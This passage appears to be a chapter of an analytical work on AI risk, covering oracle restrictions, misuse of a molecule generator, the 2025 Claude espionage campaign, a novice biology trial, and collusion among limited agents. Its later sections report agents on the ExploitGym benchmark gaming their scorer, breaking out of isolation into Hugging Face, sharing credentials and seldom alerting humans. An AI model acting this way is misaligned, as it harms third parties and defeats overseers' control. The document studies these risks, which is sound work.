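A board could make its oracle safer by restricting the kind of text it may produce. The strictest practical rule would let the oracle choose only from a list the directors had written. If the list had 16 options, the most harm the oracle could do would be to pick the worst one, and it could not add a step of its own. But the board would lose the oracle's ability to think of something new, which was probably the reason for having an oracle.

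Another restriction is to ask only questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find. According to Yudkowsky, computer scientists took about 30 years to prove that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. Anyone can check a given solution in a minute by turning the cube. A proposed protein takes longer to check, but a laboratory can test it on cells before anyone gives it to a patient. The only complete test of a five-year business strategy is to carry it out, so the restriction would rule out the board's question.

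In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. This could expose an oracle that was lying, provided the others did not have the same reasons to lie. The comparison works best for questions with one right answer. Two honest oracles would rarely produce the same 60-step plan, so users would have to ask each to criticise the other's plan and then decide which criticisms to believe. Oracles trained on similar data might also have the same blind spots.

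Limits on length and speed are easier to enforce, but in the persuasion experiments they still left the AI about as persuasive as the best group of humans. Shorter answers might give the directors more time to check each claim. However, a short answer can leave out the reasons for a step, and even a few lines of code may do damage if someone runs them.

All these restrictions slow the company down. To avoid such delays, many kinds of software already act without asking anyone. Yudkowsky mentions cars that adjust their fuel mixture and factory robots that move without first suggesting each movement to a person. A board that spends a week reviewing each step of a 60-step plan will need 60 weeks, while a competitor that lets its system act directly could finish much sooner.

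## Specialised systems whose users do the planning

When a company follows an oracle's advice, the oracle makes the plan and the company carries it out. With many specialised systems, the users do the planning too. The system designs a molecule, looks for a flaw in software or answers a question about laboratory work, and a person decides what the result is for and what to do next. Such a system scores low on most planning dimensions, so it would count as safe on the conjunctive view, but a user with harmful aims may be able to supply the planning it lacks.

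### A molecule generator with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, has software that invents molecules and scores them, penalising any it predicts will be toxic. Before a Swiss arms control conference, the company's researchers turned the penalty into a reward to find out how someone might misuse the software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 candidates within hours, including a known nerve agent. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an article on computational drug design, gives the time as under six hours.

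The generator searched among molecules rather than courses of action, and it had no model of people, laboratories or weapons. It could only add entries to a list, so it was not an agentic planner. Its profile resembles a chess engine's, with a great deal of search in a very narrow world. But unlike a chess move, which has no use away from the board, a molecule from the list could be poisonous if somebody made it.

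King's College London describes the candidates as highly toxic, but the researchers neither made nor tested any of them, so the 40,000 are only predictions. The list includes known agents, which suggests that the search was at least heading towards real poisons. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such software and how many candidates it then produces, but not that the new molecules are toxic.

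Even if they are, the list may not help an attacker much. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the fear unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. A group that could make a new poison could probably make a known one, and a longer list would not help a group that could make neither. New designs matter more where the law restricts only named substances.

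The generator supplied ideas, so people would have to provide the intention, the money and the practical chemistry. The company's researchers worried that the chemistry might not be much of an obstacle, because many firms make molecules to order and face few checks.

### Screening design tools for misuse

Biological design tools, models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, raise a similar problem. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Such models reduce the user's work by replacing some laboratory trial and error with predictions. The article proposes early reviews to weigh a model's risks and benefits.

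Safeguards could also apply at other points. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, focus on what the models can do. *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery* lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses), automatic screening of the compounds a model proposes, and controls on who may use it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers restricting the data instead.

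The reversed generator shows a weakness in automatic screening. A filter that rejects toxic compounds has to predict toxicity, and the researchers used that same kind of prediction to find toxic compounds. Anyone who runs their own copy of the software can remove the filter as easily as they can reverse the score. Even a filter that nobody can remove may let toxic compounds through if the search generates enough of them. If it missed one in 1,000, it would let through 40 out of 40,000.

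Screening therefore works better when the developer also controls access. The company's researchers recommended offering models through an online interface, where the developer can limit what users do, and setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. Neither measure restricts a model that people have already downloaded. Restricting the training data would limit a model even after people download it, but a model that has learned less about toxicity is also worse at designing safe drugs.

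Some virologists doubt that these tools add much to the danger at present. In interviews reported in *Virologist Opinions*, they questioned whether AI could design "worse" pathogens, since nature is already good at this and scientists cannot do it routinely. Some could not see why an attacker would need AI when biology already offers deadly options. The virologists expected the tools to improve. If they are right about the present, help with design currently matters less than help with the rest of an attacker's work.

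### The espionage campaign of 2025

In computer intrusion, AI agents can already do much of that work. In September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

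Claude is a general model, but the group used it as a set of specialised systems. The group's own software gave Claude one technical task at a time and kept track of the whole operation.

| Stage | What people decided | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Which organisations to attack | Very little |
| Exploring networks | Almost nothing | Nearly all the work |
| Breaking in | Whether to go ahead | Prepared and carried out the attack |
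| Going further into a network | Whether to use stolen passwords | Worked out what the passwords gave access to |
| Taking data | What to take and keep | Sorted the data by its value as intelligence |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort and, by Anthropic's count, made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results, which was about 4 to 5 per cent of the combined time.

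The hackers did a much larger share of the planning than of the labour. They set the objective, chose the targets and could call off an attack whenever their approval was needed. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

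The hackers also controlled what Claude knew. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the hackers misled it about the purpose of the tasks. It might have refused if it had seen the whole plan, so its ignorance of the wider operation made it more useful to them. A chess engine's ignorance, by contrast, makes it safer, because its model contains no people.

Outside experts disagreed about how independently Claude had worked. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, called the campaign "a hybrid model" in which an AI coordinated the work under human direction. She found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept and thought existing software could achieve similar savings. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, also thought Anthropic had probably overstated Claude's autonomy,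 although he found several details convincing. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial, but found it new and worrying that an AI had largely coordinated them.

Others doubted Anthropic's motives or its evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes security researcher Daniel Card calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". It also reports that another expert, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had not published the digital traces that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. When a US senator expressed alarm at the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being manipulated by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve their own interests (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Dan Tentler, a security company founder,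 found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than other users do (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). An Anthropic employee told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence pointing to China.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to check. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to its own model, and would have largely missed any planning that the hackers did elsewhere, so the true human share may be higher. Anthropic also corrected its first account of the speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. But the dispute is mainly about how much labour the hackers saved, since Mitrokotsa and Anthropic agree that people supervised the critical decisions.

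### A laboratory trial with novices

The hackers were professionals who could direct Claude and catch its mistakes. Less skilled users may not be able to make up for what a system lacks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

The participants had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together modelled how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

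The primary measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with access to the models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have been useful despite this result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of the people with models to succeed, against 19 per cent of the internet group. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The margin of error on the primary result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

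Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, and the range is consistent with no benefit. The result does suggest that any average benefit for novices was modest. The group with models also had more people reach 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

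Novices seem to have had difficulty turning advice into results. They may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

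The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one process. But the models are now old. Most were available when the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived six weeks later. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete half the time has since more than quadrupled, although this is weak evidence of how well they teach laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer biology models make fewer errors. They also suggest that experts may gain more than novices, because experts can ask precise questions and reject bad advice.

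### Narrow skills and narrow world models

Carlsmith considers specialisation as a way to make agentic planners safer. Developers can automate many kinds of work with separate systems, each with fewer abilities and therefore easier to keep safe. In his example, a system skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy seems much less dangerous than a general system, but about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised systems can also perform better, just as a dedicated camera takes better pictures than a phone.

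But he also sees reasons to expect general systems. A specialist may cope badly when its task changes, and several specialists can be harder to coordinate than one generalist. Current training methods also favour generality, since developers often train a broad model first and then adapt it to particular tasks. This may be the only practical approach for work with little training data, such as running a company. A product that looks specialised may therefore be a restricted general model, such as a language model that can send only chess moves.

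A truly specialised system can also be dangerous. Carlsmith argues that a system skilled at hacking and at copying itself could spread widely, one skilled at science could design a virus, and one skilled at manipulating people could decide an election.

The systems in these examples have narrow skills, but they also plan and understand the value of power. The molecule generator has both narrow skills and a narrow world model, so the two kinds of narrowness need separate treatment.

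| System | Power its skill can give | World model | Risk of loss of control | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very little | Narrow | Very low | Very low |
| Molecule generator | Potentially great | Narrow | Very low | Depends on the user |
| Specialist hacking agent with strategic awareness | Great | Broad | Substantial if its objectives conflict with people's wishes | Substantial even with an unskilled user |

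A narrow world model protects against loss of control even when the system's skill is dangerous. A molecule generator, for example, cannot plan to resist its owners. But a narrow world model doesn't protect against misuse, because the user can supply the missing understanding of people and institutions. Narrow skills protect against misuse only if they are of little use for causing harm, as with chess, or if the user cannot supply what the system lacks.

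### Judging the user and the machine together

Assessments of misuse should therefore judge the combined profile of the user and the machine. The simplest method is to take the higher of their two levels on each dimension, as in the example of the board and its oracle. The laboratory trial suggests that this method overestimates what the two can do together, because a user may be unable to apply everything a system offers.

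Studies that report uplift as a ratio, as the laboratory trial does, can make the less dangerous user look like the bigger concern. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for knowledge of some technique, a novice scores 0.1 and an expert scores 0.5. The novice can use a fifth of what the system offers, and the expert can use four-fifths. If each person works at their own level or at the level they can draw from the system, whichever is higher, the novice rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and the expert from 0.50 to 0.72. The novice improves by 80 per cent and the expert by 44 per cent, but the expert's absolute gain is almost three times as large.

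The conjunctive view is more plausible for the combined profile of user and machine than for the machine's alone. If neither can manage an essential part of the task, the combination fails, and most of the novices did fail. But developers rarely know who will use a system, and a user can hire someone with the missing skill. A developer who claims that a system is safe from misuse should therefore consider the most capable people likely to misuse it. A trial with novices is useful evidence about misuse by people like them, but it cannot support a claim that the system is safe from misuse by a state-sponsored group.

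The machine's own profile matters more for loss of control. Carlsmith counts organisations made up largely of people, such as companies and nations, as human agents, though he notes that this does not make them harmless. By that standard, the espionage operation was a human agent even if Claude did 90 per cent of the work. Its members chose the objective and could stop each attack at several points. If they had let software make the four to six critical decisions, the outcome would have depended much more on Claude's own planning, including whether it would stop when told to.

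## Many limited agents working together

A person can supply planning that an AI system lacks, and another AI system might do the same. If so, a developer could show that each of its systems is weak on some planning dimension, even though the systems working together have no such weakness.

### Bounded services and collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for building AI out of limited parts, a proposal he called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected developers to automate one task after another, including the task of developing new services. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could. But each would have a bounded task, with limited time and resources, and none would pursue its own goal across the whole collection. On this view, very capable AI does not have to include a single agent with a reason to seek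 power.

Carlsmith replies that specialised systems can act as one general agent if they are coordinated well enough. He notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. Companies far outperform individuals at work that people can do in parallel, but human abilities and values constrain them. A company made up entirely of AIs would lack both constraints.

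Suppose four services each score 0.9 on a different planning dimension and 0.1 on the other three. If we score the group by its best member on each dimension, as for a user and a machine, its lowest score is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for each service alone. Even if poor communication halves the group's scores, its lowest is 0.45, more than four times that of any single service.

The disagreement is mainly about who or what would coordinate the systems. In Drexler's proposal, people decide what the services are for and how to combine them. To become a single agent, the services would have to communicate, have some reason to help one another, and divide the work without a person. Drexler thought developers could prevent collusion by using systems that differ in design, training and task, and that have no history of working together.

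Bengio and colleagues are more worried about collusion, including between narrow agents with complementary skills. They point out that AI systems can exchange information quickly and run many copies of themselves in parallel. Copies of one model meet none of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion unless developers at least give them different tasks and keep them apart.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

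In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of data. OpenAI tried to keep copies of the models apart, with each agent working alone and without open access to the internet, but some of the agents found one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

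The agents all used the same internal store of software packages, where agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May. After agents took control of the store and overloaded it, OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the notes. OpenAI resumed testing the next day.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents start new message boards in the rebuilt store. On the main one, 53 agents post 1,188 messages in the first three hours. |
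| 9 | One agent starts to coordinate large joint projects. |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them to the board. |
| 11 | Agents read private data from Hugging Face's servers in the early morning and run their own commands there by the afternoon. |
| 12 | Many agents stop at about 1:30 am, including all the main coordinators. Others extend their access to more of Hugging Face's systems. |
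| 13 | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible. |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

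### What the agents appeared to want

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, because the flaw they had to use did not give access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours the agents had found another way to get the flags, a cheat that worked for every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the following days looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

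According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. They used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 per cent.

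Hugging Face had instead concluded from its own records that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI also reports that the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of motive than Hugging Face because they could read the agents' reasoning, but they did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The two motives also overlapped, since another agent's transcript might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

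On any of these accounts, the agents sought access because it would help them pass a test. This behavior is a small-scale example of the incentive in Carlsmith's argument. Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents had any aim beyond the tests, and the agents reasoned about hiding from people only rarely and weakly. They reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

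### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. About ten hours later, a second agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the second agent became one of the group's main coordinators.

This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. The coordinator pursued three approaches at once: replacing the program under attack with an easier one, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scoring itself. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, and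 those taking part often specialised in one part of the work.

The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an agent asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering. The rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none objected.

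Some projects depended on agents risking their own results. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it normally learns nothing about the scoring that follows. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they submitted. At least one of these attempts revealed part of the command that ran the scorer. An agent working alone could not have benefited from this experiment, because its run would have ended before the result arrived.

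Drexler's approach would be safer if some members of a group reported the others to people. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. But a scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

### The profile of one agent and of the group

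| Dimension | One agent | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of concern | Mainly its own test | The tests of many agents, including those still running after a member had finished |
| Horizon of competence | Long; some agents had the budget to work for days | Longer; agents handed unfinished projects to one another |
| Search effort | High | Much higher, with some duplicated work |
| Breadth of world model | Broad | Better informed, but with the same false belief about the scorer |
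| Range of action | Narrow by design, though agents could extend it | Every credential, tool and point of access that members shared |

The group gained most in search effort and range of action, and both gains came largely from sharing. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making each one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one makes all three is 0.07 per cent. If the 700 share every discovery, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance that the group makes all three is 99.7 per cent.

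These figures are invented and assume that each agent's chance of success is independent of the others', which is too optimistic for copies of one model. But the attack roughly followed this pattern. One agent found the credentials and later a way to read private data, and another reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. Hundreds of agents then targeted Hugging Face, and one of them ran commands on its servers. An agent that joined late could start from the latest point of access without repeating the earlier work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack.

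The group's horizon of competence was longer because later agents could continue work that earlier ones had started. The board kept agents' findings, tools and passwords after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access there.

This continuity would complicate Osogami's proposed limit on how many actions an agent may take without human involvement. A series of short-lived agents could carry out a long plan while each stayed within its limit. A regulator would have to count the actions of the whole group, which requires knowing which agents belong to it.

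It is harder to judge how far into the future the agents' concern extended. Agents that risked their own tests gave weight to results that would come after their runs had ended, but those results were still part of the same set of tests. There was little sign that the group's concern reached the distant future, though it did cover more agents.

The group also depended heavily on a few members. When the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, activity on the board fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. Removing coordinators may therefore disrupt such a group effectively. Removing this group's means of communication had worked only briefly, since agents had new boards running within about a day of the tests resuming.

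### How much the group added

The incident supports the claim that a group can do more than its members can alone more strongly than the claim that harmless components can form a dangerous group. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on one internal research model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were general models with broad knowledge and strong hacking skills, rather than specialised services that filled each other's gaps, and OpenAI was running them with safeguards turned off.

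OpenAI's report also suggests that single agents could do a great deal. According to the report, two agents independently took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July, and one of them then reached the internet. The report attributes the main chain of access at Hugging Face to an instance of the research model, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe breakthroughs by several agents. If one agent could have completed the chain, the group may mainly have made the attack faster and larger.

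Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. They base this on the transcripts, because nobody ran the same agents without a message board for comparison, and the investigators could not do so because OpenAI had deactivated the research model. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

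The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. They found mistakes in its analysis and warn that it may overstate how well the agents coordinated. The number of messages and the main events are more certain, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, and OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records support the timeline.

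OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. The agents got into Hugging Face to look for a general way to deceive the scorer, but had not found one by 13 July, so OpenAI's claim that the collective achieved its objectives is too strong. In a personal essay from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a judgement about future systems, which the investigation did not test.

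How the group formed is more directly relevant to Drexler's proposal. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes this training carried over to improvised channels, which agents had also used during training, sometimes to their benefit. The agents had similar training, similar tasks and a common obstacle, so Drexler's safeguards against collusion were almost entirely absent. The main barrier was OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents, which failed because they shared one service.

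A more varied set of services might have cooperated less. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. Services from different developers would lack some of this shared understanding. But companies have commercial reasons to make different agents work together, and a standard way of exchanging messages would restore much of that understanding.

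### Experiments on groups and single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used controlled experiments to test when a group of agents outperforms a single agent. It compared single agents with four kinds of group across 180 configurations. Both had the same tools and the same total number of tokens, so a group could not do better simply by using more tokens.

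The results depended on the structure of the task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate parts, a group with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse. When agents divided the work, they used up tokens communicating, and each had only part of the information. Groups also tended to do little better than a single agent, or worse, once the single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the tasks.

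Kim, Gu and colleagues found that, by their measure, agents working separately without checking each other amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a central coordinator. If a project passes through 20 agents and each has a 3 per cent chance of adding a serious mistake, the project has a 54 per cent chance of finishing without one. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of the mistakes raises that chance to 86 per cent.

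Groups of agents do better when they are allowed more computing power. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reports that a lead agent with several assistants outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal test of research tasks. Such groups used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use explained most of the variation in performance on a related test of web browsing. Much of a group's advantage may therefore come from extra searching, which a single agent could partly match if it were allowed as many tokens and could use them well.

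Each new OpenAI agent added computing power to the group, because the agents did not have to share one budget. Searching for passwords and weaknesses also suits a group, because members can look in different places and only one needs to succeed. Later stages of a break-in depend more on earlier ones, but the board let agents build on confirmed results.

The agents were good at correcting mistakes they could observe. When some of them proposed explanations for a series of unexpected restarts, others reported counterexamples and the group dropped the theories. They had no such feedback about the scorer, and repeated messages about its supposed check led newcomers to accept the same mistake. The false belief wasted much of the group's effort, but it also helped turn an attempt to cheat on a test into an attack on another company.
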